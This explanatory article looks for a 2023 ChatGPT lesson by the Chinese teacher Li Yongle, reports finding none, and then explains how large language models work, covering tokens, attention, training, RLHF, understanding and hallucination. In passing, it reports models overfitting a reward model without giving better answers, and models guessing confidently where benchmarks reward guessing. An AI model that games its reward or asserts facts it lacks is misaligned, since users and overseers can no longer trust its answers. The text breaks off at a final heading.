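# Li Yongle's 2023 video explanations of ChatGPT and large language models

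## Who is Li Yongle, and what did he publish about ChatGPT in 2023?

ChatGPT is a chat service that the American company OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, which is a neural network (a mathematical function made of many simple connected units) trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Hu Lin (胡琳, 2025) introduced the technology the same way in lecture slides at Sichuan University.

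Li Yongle (李永乐) is a Chinese physics teacher who became famous for short science lessons that he films in front of a chalkboard. His viewers know him as 李永乐老师, "Teacher Li Yongle", and by 2021 he had more than ten million followers online. He covers whatever people are talking about, such as a Mars launch, a mortgage rate or a party trick. ChatGPT was that kind of subject in 2023, so anyone who knows his channel would expect an episode on it.

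### The record for 2023

Six web searches in Chinese and English found no lesson by Li about ChatGPT from 2023. A search for a lesson of his on neural networks from before ChatGPT's launch also found nothing.

Failing to find a ChatGPT lesson by Li is weak evidence that he made none. His YouTube channel would not load, the searches did not cover the Chinese video app Xigua or the messaging service WeChat, and only one query named the video site Bilibili. Xigua is the most serious gap, because Li signed an exclusive contract with that app in 2020 and had his largest known audience there. General search engines also tend to miss what people post inside Chinese apps. A lesson on ChatGPT may well be on one of these platforms, but until someone finds it, it would be unfair to attribute any phrase, analogy or mistake about the technology to him.

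If an episode does surface on YouTube, it should be easy to check. The language-learning site Hacking Chinese recommended his lessons in March 2021, and its *Learning science in Chinese with 李永乐老师* notes that the videos have Chinese subtitles and that YouTube offers a full, time-stamped transcript. Some also have an English version, probably a machine translation, which the writer found good enough to follow the argument. For now, the Chinese explanations of ChatGPT that anyone can inspect come from other teachers, among them Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅), in his slides *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理* ("Understand the Principles of Generative AI in One Lesson").

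### From the classroom to Xigua

Li's career before ChatGPT is much better documented. Wang Qian profiled him in China Daily's *Equating science with fun* in September 2020, when he was 37. He had studied physics as an undergraduate at Peking University, then earned a master's degree in electronic engineering at Tsinghua University. Since 2009 he had taught physics at the High School Affiliated to Renmin University of China in Beijing, which Wang counts among the capital's best. His degrees don't make him a specialist in machine learning, but they suggest he would be comfortable with the mathematics behind a neural network.

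Li began recording lessons because he stayed up until midnight preparing plans, notes and quizzes in his first years as a teacher, and, as he told Wang, what a teacher writes on a chalkboard disappears while a recording stays online for a long time. In 2015 he opened a public WeChat account called Toilet Classroom so that students could study in spare moments. He posted clips of five to ten minutes on physics and mathematics, most of which he recorded in his own classroom after school. The American magazine *The Diplomat* compared the plan to a Chinese version of Khan Academy, the free online learning platform.

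Li became famous in 2017, when his students filmed him explaining leap years and put the video online, where it drew tens of millions of views in a day. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. This rule keeps the average calendar year, at 365.2425 days, close to the length of the cycle of the seasons, which is about 365.2422 days. The video's popularity persuaded Li that the public wanted such lessons, and by the time of Wang's profile he had posted over 400 videos.

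He then had more than 11 million followers on Xigua. Half a year later, Hacking Chinese gave higher figures of 13 million on Xigua and 1.6 million on YouTube, the most recent found. It also counted "almost 400" videos, fewer than Wang had counted, so at least one of the two totals is inaccurate. Follower counts don't measure how many people watch a given lesson. One of his 2019 hits had about 2.6 million views on Xigua when he had over 11 million followers there, and some of those were surely repeat views. A 2023 lesson on ChatGPT could have reached millions of people, but the follower count alone isn't enough to show that it did.

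The contract with Xigua dates from late July 2020. Under it, Li planned to record free basic high-school classes with other science presenters on the app. He said the aim was equal access to education, so that a pupil who couldn't get to a classroom, or a parent trying to help with homework, could follow the lessons at little cost. China had 773 million short-video users in March 2020, 125 million more than at the end of 2018, according to a China Internet Network Information Center report that Wang cites. Li's fans had nicknamed him Yongle Dadian, after the Chinese encyclopedia whose title contains his given name.

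His current post is unclear. A guest named Li Yongle talked about AI on the video programme 赛博对话 ("Cyber Dialogue") in June 2026 and is probably the same man, but neither the programme's *AI迭代速度有多快？* (2026) nor the companion clip *AI对教育是好是坏？* (2026) gives his school or job title. The name alone doesn't identify him, since another Li Yongle writes mathematics books for China's postgraduate entrance exam.

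### How he teaches

In a typical video, Li teaches at a chalkboard, facing a camera on a tripod. He opens with a story from daily life or the news, then explains the physics or mathematics behind it. When China launched Tianwen 1, its first independent mission to Mars, on 23 July 2020, he posted a lesson on how the engineers had chosen the date. The date depended on the Hohmann transfer orbit, half an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and Mars's orbit at the other. A spacecraft on this path needs comparatively little fuel, but it has to leave at a time that lets it reach the far end of the ellipse when Mars is there. These launch opportunities occur only about every 26 months.

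Li's hit video of 2019 is an example of his method. It explains the "chair challenge", which was then going round social media. The player stands with toes to a wall, takes two steps back, bends forward until the head touches the wall, lifts a chair to the chest and tries to stand up. Women seemed to manage this easily, while men seemed unable to do it at all. In the six-minute video, Li and a friend first try the challenge. Li then draws gravity, the supporting force and the position of the body's centre of gravity on the board.

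In rough terms, once the head leaves the wall, only the floor supports the player, who can keep balance only if the combined centre of gravity of body and chair lies above the feet. If each step back is one foot-length, somebody with large feet ends up farther from the wall and has to lean farther forward, which puts the centre of gravity in front of the toes. According to China Daily, Li concluded that men's larger feet were the whole explanation.

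The answer is satisfying but not quite complete, because men are also taller on average. If a whole body, feet included, were a tenth larger, the geometry of the pose would be the same, so foot length can matter only in proportion to the rest of the body. The result also depends on how the body's weight is distributed and on the chair's weight relative to the player's. Li may have covered all this at the board, since the newspaper summarizes his reasoning in only a couple of sentences. A viewer who remembers "it's the feet" has still learned something true about balance, but would wrongly predict the result for a tall man with proportionally large feet.

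Other lessons do better on this kind of test. Hacking Chinese singles out one that uses a job-interview puzzle about rats and poison to teach binary numbers. In the usual version of the puzzle, one of 1,000 bottles contains a slow poison, and the solver has ten rats and time for only one round of tests. The solver gives each bottle a ten-digit binary number. The first rat drinks from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second rat from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. Afterwards the solver writes 1 for each dead rat and 0 for each survivor, in order, which gives the number of the poisoned bottle. Ten rats are enough for 2^10 = 1,024 bottles.

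Li then rejects the popular story that the German philosopher Leibniz took his binary system from the *Yijing*, the Chinese Book of Changes. The story would flatter Li's huge Chinese audience, and the book's eight trigrams, each a stack of three broken or whole lines, look very much like three-digit binary numbers. But Li tells his viewers that Leibniz learned of the book too late for it to have influenced his work.

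The writer at Hacking Chinese had got through about half of the library and seldom felt that Li skipped anything important. In a lesson on the 2019 Nobel prize in economics, which went to three economists for experiments on reducing poverty, Li starts from basic principles and builds up what the viewer needs to understand the award. Linge (2020), in *李永乐老师 (Chinese Science teacher on YouTube)*, a short recommendation on the same site, also found the lessons clear and logically structured. Both were recommending him to people learning Chinese, and the longer article's author says they are not a science teacher, so the recommendations are decent evidence of his clarity but weaker evidence of his accuracy. The longer article's complaints are about his delivery. The writer finds his handwriting hard to read and thinks he speaks at least 50% too fast. The pace lets him cover a good deal in a few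 minutes, but it leaves viewers little time to notice a missing step.

Li does not claim original expertise in all these fields. "I just reproduce and reorganize the knowledge in books or online," he told Wang. This approach is safe for topics like leap years or orbits, which were settled long ago. It would have been riskier for a lesson about a product a few months old, because he would have had to rely on the explanations available at the time, and OpenAI had not published full technical details of the system.

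### Criticism

Li's popularity brought complaints. Some parents of his pupils wondered whether he was giving his school job his full attention while making so many videos. Some viewers thought some of his videos were not serious enough, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, debated whether his lessons and teaching methods had much value. China Daily does not report any reply from Li to the parents.

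Li responded to the criticism that he was not serious by arguing that popular science has to spread knowledge in a simplified form, which sometimes means giving an explanation that people can relate to and that is "not too rigorous". He admitted that the criticism had made him angry at first and said he was learning not to take it personally.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish harmless omissions from those that weaken an explanation. The leap-year rule leaves out a drift of about one day in three thousand years that remains even after the 400-year correction, but this won't harm anyone who relies on the rule. "It's the feet" leaves out a condition that the explanation needs. China Daily doesn't name any video that the critics thought mistaken, so we can't tell which kind of omission bothered them, or whether they simply disliked the jokes.

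## How does ChatGPT produce text, and how was this explained to Chinese audiences in 2023?

ChatGPT writes its answers one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a Chinese character. The model takes in all the text so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Hung-yi Lee centred the explanation of ChatGPT on this loop in a 2023 machine-learning course at National Taiwan University. The slides *Chat-GPT 背後的關鍵技術* ("The Key Technology behind ChatGPT") describe what ChatGPT really does as 文字接龍, a word-chain game. If a user asks for Taiwan's highest mountain, 玉山 (Yushan), the model first takes the question and outputs 玉, then takes the question plus 玉 and outputs 山.

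The same loop appears as a few lines of code in the slides of Li Xihan (李锡涵), *简明的ChatGPT原理介绍* ("A Concise Introduction to ChatGPT"). The slides are undated, but the newest dated works they cite are from 2023. The program starts with the question 你叫什么名字 (what is your name?), followed by an end-of-question marker. It gets one token from the model, appends it to the list and repeats until the model outputs an end-of-answer marker. The result is 我叫Bard (my name is Bard), after Google's chatbot of the time. Li Xihan, who works at University College London, warns against concluding from this that the model must be simple inside, since a programmer also only ever presses the next key.

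A program that repeatedly extends a text can also hold a conversation, because a conversation is a kind of text. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares the conversation to a film script with the AI assistant's reply torn off. The software adds the user's message to the script, and the model fills in what the assistant would say next.

### Turning text into numbers

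A neural network can only do arithmetic, so the text has to become numbers first. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. OpenAI's guide for programmers gives the example "ChatGPT is great!", which becomes six tokens, beginning with "Chat", "G" and "PT". A Chinese site reposted the guide with a translation as *Chat completions Beta 聊天交互*.

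The guide also warns that in some languages a token can be shorter than a single character. This happens in Chinese because GPT tokenizers work with the bytes in which a computer stores text. Most Chinese characters take up three bytes, so the tokenizer may split an uncommon one into two or three tokens. Lee and Li Xihan use only whole characters and words in their examples, which are much easier to follow on a slide.

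Each token then needs a numerical form that the network can use. Li Xihan explains this with four animals. The simplest method is to number them as in a dictionary, with cat as 1, dog as 2, cow as 3 and sheep as 4, but the order means nothing. Another is to give each animal a row of four digits with a single 1 in it, so that cat is 1000 and dog is 0100. This makes every animal equally far from every other, but the numbers still carry no information about what the words mean.

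The third way is an embedding, a list of numbers that places each token at a point in space. On the slides, cat is at (0.1, 0.2), dog at (0.2, 0.1), cow at (0.8, 0.7) and sheep at (0.7, 0.8). The distance between cat and dog is about 0.14, while the distance between cat and cow is about 0.86, so the two pets are close together and far from the farm animals. Training sets these numbers, and real models use far more than two per token. GPT-3 uses 12,288, according to *ChatGPT 调研报告* ("ChatGPT Research Report"), a report by Che, Yang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology dated 6 March 2023. The model also adds numbers that mark each token's position, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words.

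China Daily gave general readers a version of this idea on 27 March 2023. The entrepreneur Wang Jianshuo (王建硕) told the newspaper that three coordinates are enough to specify a point in three-dimensional space, but that it might take thousands to specify an object people talk about. His example was an apple, which is edible, is a fruit, comes in red or green, grows on a tree and is usually less than 10 centimetres across. "Edible", "sweet" and "fruit" don't distinguish an apple from a banana, but adding shape and colour does. Wang called this GPT's basic algorithm and thought that human brains use countless such models without our noticing.

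Wang called these coordinates 参数, "parameters". The term usually refers to the adjustable numbers inside the network, so a reader who went on from the newspaper to a technical article would find the word used differently.

The rest of the article says little about how ChatGPT produces text. Zhou Xiao (周骁) of Renmin University sorts AI systems into those that play games, those that recognize images and those that handle language. Ge Junbo (葛均波), a hospital president in Shanghai, explains the letters in GPT: "generative" because the system creates new content, whereas a search engine only finds it, "pretrained" because it has already trained on existing data, and "transformer" after an architecture that handles long texts more efficiently. The article doesn't mention that the model predicts the next token. Wang's comparison covers only one step of the process, but it was the main explanation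 China Daily's readers got.

### How attention relates the tokens

A word's embedding from the vocabulary is the same in every sentence, even though its meaning often changes. *Lecture 3* (Xie, 2025), a mathematics lecture at Tsinghua University, gives two English sentences that end in "bank". One person swims across the river to get to the other bank, and another crosses the road to get cash from the bank. To distinguish the two meanings, the model has to let "river" or "cash" change the numbers for "bank". Transformers, the type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, do this with an operation called attention.

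Li Xihan explains attention with three pieces of fruit. An apple lies at (−2, 1), a pear at (−1, 1) and a banana at (0, 1), and a viewer at (0, 0) looks towards the pear. Comparing the direction of the gaze with the direction of each fruit gives a match of 0.949 for the apple, 1 for the pear and 0.707 for the banana. The viewer takes in a mixture of all three fruits in those proportions. In technical terms, the gaze is the query, the position of a fruit is its key, and the fruit is its value.

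In a transformer every token has a query, a key and a value. The model computes them from the token's current list of numbers, using three tables of parameters that training has set. To update the fourth token in a text, it then goes through these steps:

1. It compares the fourth query with the keys of tokens 1 to 4. For each key, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results (a dot product), which gives a score.
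2. It turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1. The function for this is softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds them up. The sum carries information from all four tokens into the new list of numbers for the fourth.

This rule gives a slightly different result for the fruit. The dot products are 3 for the apple, 2 for the pear and 1 for the banana, and softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The apple gets the most weight even though the viewer is looking at the pear, because its key is longer and the dot product depends on length as well as direction. The gaze analogy introduces the idea well, but the formula a couple of slides later is better for computing an example.

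In a GPT model, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In 今天天气很 (the weather today is very), 天气 (weather) can take in information from 今天 (today) but not from 很 (very). Che and colleagues point out that such a model has access only to the preceding text, which suits a program that has to write from left to right.

An ordinary network that connected every position in the text to every other would need separate parameters for each pair of positions. Chen Jianfei (陈键飞) calculates in the Tsinghua course slides *Transformer* that with 8,000 tokens, 2,048 numbers per token and 100 layers, this comes to about 27 quadrillion parameters, which is some 150,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. If the text had 8,001 tokens, the network would also have no parameters for the last one. Attention avoids both problems by using the same three tables at every position.

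According to Che and colleagues, GPT-3 repeats the process in 96 layers, each with 96 sets of queries, keys and values working in parallel. Every layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token's numbers separately. Sanderson and Sun describe it as extra capacity for storing patterns of language from training. The linguist Yuan (2024), in *ChatGPT 等大模型的语言处理机制及其理论蕴涵*, starts with a sentence containing an ambiguous pronoun and explains how attention and feed-forward networks track the grammatical and semantic relations between words.

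### From scores to the next token

After the last layer, the model uses the list of numbers for the final token to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the question about the chatbot's name, Li Xihan shows 我 (I) with a score of 0.35, 叫 (am called) with 0.12 and 你 (you) with 0.05. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as it turns matches into weights inside attention.

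In an invented example of the arithmetic, the text so far is 今天天气很 ("the weather today is very") and the vocabulary has only three possible continuations: 好 (good) with a score of 4, 热 (hot) with 2 and 冷 (cold) with 1.

| Next token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 好 (good) | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 |
| 热 (hot) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| 冷 (cold) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

The third column adds up to 64.71, and dividing each entry by this total gives the probabilities, which add up to 0.99 rather than 1 because of rounding. 好 scores two points higher than 热, which makes it more than seven times as likely, because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities.

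The software then has to choose a token. If it always takes the one with the highest score, the answer is 好 every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, 好 comes up in about 84 of 100 attempts and 冷 in about four. Li Xihan also mentions the compromise of drawing only from the few tokens with the highest scores. If only the top two are kept, 冷 is excluded, and the probabilities of 好 and 热 become about 0.88 and 0.12.

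This is why the same question can get different answers. Lee used this point to argue against the common belief that ChatGPT's developers had stocked it with ready-made replies. The course slides *對 ChatGPT 的常見誤解* ("Common Misconceptions about ChatGPT") illustrate this belief with a joke book from which the program would pick a joke whenever someone asked for one.

Sanderson and Sun say that text looks much more natural when the model sometimes picks a less likely word, but Che and colleagues list the resulting variation among ChatGPT's weaknesses. They also list its sensitivity to wording, since it could fail at a request and then succeed when the same request was rephrased. Both views of variation can be right, because it is useful when writing a poem but a nuisance when checking facts.

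### How pretraining sets the parameters

The model computes the scores for 好 and 冷 using its parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. Sanderson and Sun compare these parameters to the dials on a huge machine. The dials start at random positions, so the machine produces gibberish at first. Pretraining then gradually adjusts them to improve the predictions.

For this the model needs many texts with known continuations, and Lee's slides describe two sources. Human teachers could write pairs of questions and answers, such as the one about Taiwan's highest mountain, but they can only write so many, and a model trained on these alone might fail when asked for the highest mountain in the world. Ordinary web text supplies texts and their continuations without any extra work. The sentence 今天天气很好 contains several exercises: 今天 is followed by 天气, 今天天气 by 很, and 今天天气很 by 好. Che and colleagues give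 the general rule for the first GPT model, which predicts token number *i* from the *i* − 1 tokens before it.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. The usual measure, the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. If the text in the invented example continues with 好, the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

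The next step is to calculate the gradient, the rates at which the loss would change as each score rises. With softmax, each rate is the token's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the true token and 0 for the others. The rates are −0.16 for 好, 0.11 for 热 and 0.04 for 冷. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts these from the old scores, giving 4.16, 1.89 and 0.96. Softmax now gives 好 a probability of about 0.87, and the loss falls to 0.13.

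An unlikely continuation changes the probabilities much more. If the text had continued with 冷, the loss would have been 3.17, and the same kind of step would have raised the probability of 冷 from 0.04 to about 0.19.

The example applies the step directly to the scores to keep the arithmetic short. In real training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each parameter contributed to the loss, and the training program then adjusts the parameters, usually by tiny amounts. The same parameters also produce the scores for other texts, so a correction after one sentence about the weather slightly changes the predictions for many other sentences. This helps explain how a model can make sensible predictions for text it has never processed.

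Training takes an enormous number of such corrections. Sanderson and Sun estimate that someone reading day and night would need more than 2,600 years to get through GPT-3's training text. The Chinese explanations gave very different figures for its size. Che and colleagues put it at 45 terabytes, and Zhang Junping (张军平) of Fudan University gave China Daily the same figure for ChatGPT. Li Xihan put it at 600 gigabytes, about one seventy-fifth as much. The gap probably comes from filtering, since OpenAI reported starting with 45 terabytes of compressed web text for GPT-3 and keeping about 570 gigabytes.

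Pretraining produces a model that continues any text. OpenAI then turned this model into an assistant through post-training, which used example answers and human ratings.

### What readers heard about jobs and risks

Many people in 2023 wanted to know how ChatGPT would affect their work, and China Daily covered the question at length. Qu Xiaobo (屈小博), a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, admitted that researchers like him were worried too, but he expected AI to raise productivity and create more jobs than it destroyed. Because people who lose their jobs may lack the skills for the new ones, he called for lifelong learning and state-provided training. Wang was more optimistic, saying that cars had put coachmen out of work but that there are now far more drivers than there ever were coachmen.

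A painter in the same article dismissed AI pictures as soulless collages of material from the internet. Wang thought AI would acquire a survival instinct within five years, though it might take much longer to act on it. His evidence was that a chatbot had kept answering questions about the nature of life for days. A program can do that by repeatedly predicting the next token, without any such instinct.

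In October 2023, Hu told a library audience at Sichuan University that AI was central to future competitiveness and that everyone urgently needed to learn to use it. One line of the lecture explained how ChatGPT produces text. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to try the tool, but it does little to help a user judge the answers.

Che and colleagues wrote in their preface that ChatGPT would replace many people's jobs, but they wrote more about other risks, including cheating, fake news, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on a chatbot. They doubted that software could detect the cheating. OpenAI's own detector, released in January 2023, recognized only 26% of AI-written texts in the company's tests.

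They also feared that a few rich companies would monopolize the technology. According to their report, a single training run for GPT-3 would take 355 years on one graphics processor and cost $4.6 million even at the lowest cloud prices. In China Daily, Zhang put the figure for ChatGPT at $12 million. Neither figure is a cost reported by OpenAI, and they refer to different systems, so they indicate only the rough scale.

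According to the Harbin report, each era of language technology had lasted about half as long as the one before: 40 years for hand-written rules, 20 for early machine learning, 10 for deep learning and five for pretrained models. If the pattern held, the ChatGPT era would last two or three years and end around 2025. The report calls this forecast a bold guess. It looks wrong so far, because the leading chatbots of late 2026 are far more capable but still run on large language models.

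## Which simplifications do such explanations make, and how accurate are they?

Popular explanations of ChatGPT rely on a few short claims: it only predicts the next word, it works like a brain, it is statistics without understanding, and its fluent answers may be false. Li is on record making only the last claim, and only from June 2026. The others come from other explainers. Each claim is right about some part of the system.

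### "It only predicts the next word"

This is a good description of pretraining and of how the model outputs text, but it omits post-training, which turned a program that continues text into an assistant. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions.

OpenAI published its method almost nine months before ChatGPT's launch. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate more highly. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement, in three steps:

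1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained the model on about 13,000 of these examples. This step is still next-token prediction, but on text chosen to show how an assistant should reply.
2. The model produced four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. From such rankings OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores.
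3. The model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the version from step 1, since it might otherwise drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

The reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. If the contractor did choose A, training widens the gap between the scores.

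Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred the RLHF version about 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the larger RLHF model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. These comparisons measure how much people liked the answers to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent, so they don't show that the small model knew more than GPT-3.

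Some Chinese-language explanations did cover this stage. 五分鐘心理學 ("Five-Minute Psychology"), a popular series from Hong Kong, describes the human rankings, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Zhu Yashu and Liu Bibo (朱雅姝, 刘碧波, 2024), in the Tsinghua report *大型语言模型行业图谱* ("Industry Map of Large Language Models"), credit RLHF with improving ChatGPT beyond what adding parameters alone could achieve.

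Human ratings are slow to collect, and a model can learn to score higher with the reward model without giving better answers. Answers to some problems can be checked more reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, a program checks them, and the training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the group's average.

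Suppose that one of four solutions is correct and scores 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct solution gets an adjusted score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solution more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

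DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero this way without first training it on example solutions. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its solutions grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches. But the solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added example solutions and more training to make R1.

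After post-training, the model still gives a probability to every possible next token, but these probabilities no longer estimate how an ordinary web text would continue, because they also reflect which answers people liked and which passed a check. The word "only" was therefore already wrong for ChatGPT in 2023 and has become more misleading since. MIT Sloan (2023) now recommends its own explanatory video on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for the basic concepts, but notes that the technology has evolved.

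### "It works like a brain"

The physicist Stephen Wolfram's 2023 essay on ChatGPT reached Chinese audiences in several forms, including *ChatGPT在做什么 第5章神经网络 gtp的脑神经*, a bilingual reading on the audio platform Ximalaya. Wolfram calls neural networks "simple idealizations of how brains seem to work" and traces them to the 1940s. The history is correct, and the comparison is broadly accurate because brains and neural networks both produce complex behaviour from many connected units.

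Each artificial "neuron" just evaluates a simple numerical function, according to Wolfram's account, which CSDN's *Neural Nets* reposted with a translation. A typical one multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.1, it outputs 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5.

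A biological neuron sends electrical pulses, up to about a thousand a second by Wolfram's figure, and the timing of incoming pulses affects what it does. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London simulated one cortical neuron in detail and trained artificial networks to reproduce its behaviour to the millisecond. This took a network of five to eight layers, so a single artificial "neuron" is much simpler than a biological one.

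A parameter corresponds more closely to a connection between neurons than to a neuron, so comparing GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons can wrongly suggest that GPT-3 is larger. Wolfram estimates that each neuron has thousands of connections, which makes at least 100 trillion in all, hundreds of times GPT-3's parameter count.

Artificial networks also learn differently from brains. Backpropagation sends precise error corrections backwards through the whole network, and neuroscientists haven't established that the brain does anything equivalent. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, while a child of 13 has probably encountered fewer than 100 million words. Unlike a brain, which keeps changing as it works, a chatbot normally keeps the same parameters while people use it.

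Some evidence still supports the comparison. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) used the internal activity of language models to predict recordings of people's brain activity as they read or listened to sentences. The models that were better at predicting the next word generally matched the recordings better. This suggests that brains and language models represent sentences in partly similar ways, but not that they compute those representations by the same mechanism.

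A neural network lesson credited to Li Yongle is probably not by the physics teacher. Cognitive Technology Team's *Introduction to Neural Networks by Professor Li Yongle* credits the lesson to a "renowned graduate exam instructor", which fits the mathematics author of the same name. The description may have confused the two men, but it can't be used as evidence about the physics teacher.

### "It is statistics without understanding"

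Science programmes disagree about whether models like ChatGPT understand language. The description of UCSD-TV's *How Does ChatGPT Work?* (2023) attributes ChatGPT's replies to "statistical patterns rather than true comprehension". According to the summary of NOVA's *How Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Work*, a model has to understand a sentence to predict its next word well. The programmes agree on the mechanism, so they must disagree about what counts as understanding.

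*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Bender and Koller, makes the best-known case that language models don't understand language. Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker wants to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a model trained on text alone receives only forms, so it can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

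They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and reply in one person's place. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out what would help.

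One objection to the definition comes from Piantadosi and Hill, who argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. The argument also covers only systems trained on form alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some of the meaning of computer code if its training data included tests of what the code should do. Training that runs a model's programs and rewards correct results supplies this kind of information, and many current models also learn from images. The argument therefore applies less directly to models trained in these ways than to GPT-3.

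*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its internal activity contained patterns associated with "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model instead wrote a line ending in "habit".

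This is good evidence of planning, because the researchers changed the supposed plan and the text changed with it. A program that outputs one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead. But the method relies on a simplified replacement for the model, leaves part of the model's computation unexplained, and gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Planning a rhyme also doesn't show that the model has a concept of a rabbit in Bender and Koller's sense, since a poet with a rhyming dictionary could plan one in a half-learned language.

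Language models can do more than repeat their training text, though people often confuse that question with this dispute. In October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, until then a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the solutions of hard problems. The release included a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. Nobody had found a proof before, so the model could not have copied one from its training text. One can still deny that the model understands its proof, but not on the grounds that it only copies.

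### "Fluent text is not reliable text"

Some early introductions made ChatGPT sound able to do almost anything. In slides from February 2023, Zhang Zhengde (张正德) compared it to a seemingly all-powerful "hexagonal warrior", Chinese slang for an all-rounder, that could write papers, fix programs and even replace Google's search engine. Using it as a search engine was the riskiest of these suggestions, because ChatGPT then normally answered without looking anything up.

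A model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false or has no basis. *ChatGPT與AI帶給教育哪些挑戰與機會?* (2023), a programme from the Taiwanese radio station 國立教育廣播電臺, called this 一本正經地胡說八道, a popular phrase meaning "talking nonsense with a straight face". Qin Tao (秦涛), in a Chinese survey submitted in June 2023, wrote that ChatGPT makes factual errors because it generates text by probability. This is reasonable but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why a model gets one fact right and another wrong.

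Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a fuller answer in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it was known, and got three different wrong dates. A model can learn spelling from regular patterns across many texts, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so if the training text mentions a person's birthday once or not at all, the model has little basis for producing the right date.

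An old statistical result makes this precise. In a large random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This estimate assumes that the model answers even when it lacks the fact, since a model that replied "I don't know" in those cases would not hallucinate.

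Post-training could teach a model to do this, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing is always the better strategy. OpenAI illustrated the effect with a factual quiz on which its older model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and only 26% wrong because it declined to answer about half of the questions, but it would rank below o4-mini if only correct answers counted.

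Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. Below that, the model scores better by answering "I don't know".

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests one way this can go wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found internal patterns that make the model decline a question by default, and others that switch off this refusal when a name is familiar. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the patterns for familiar names, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. A half-familiar name can probably cause the same failure without any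 intervention.

### Li's advice in June 2026

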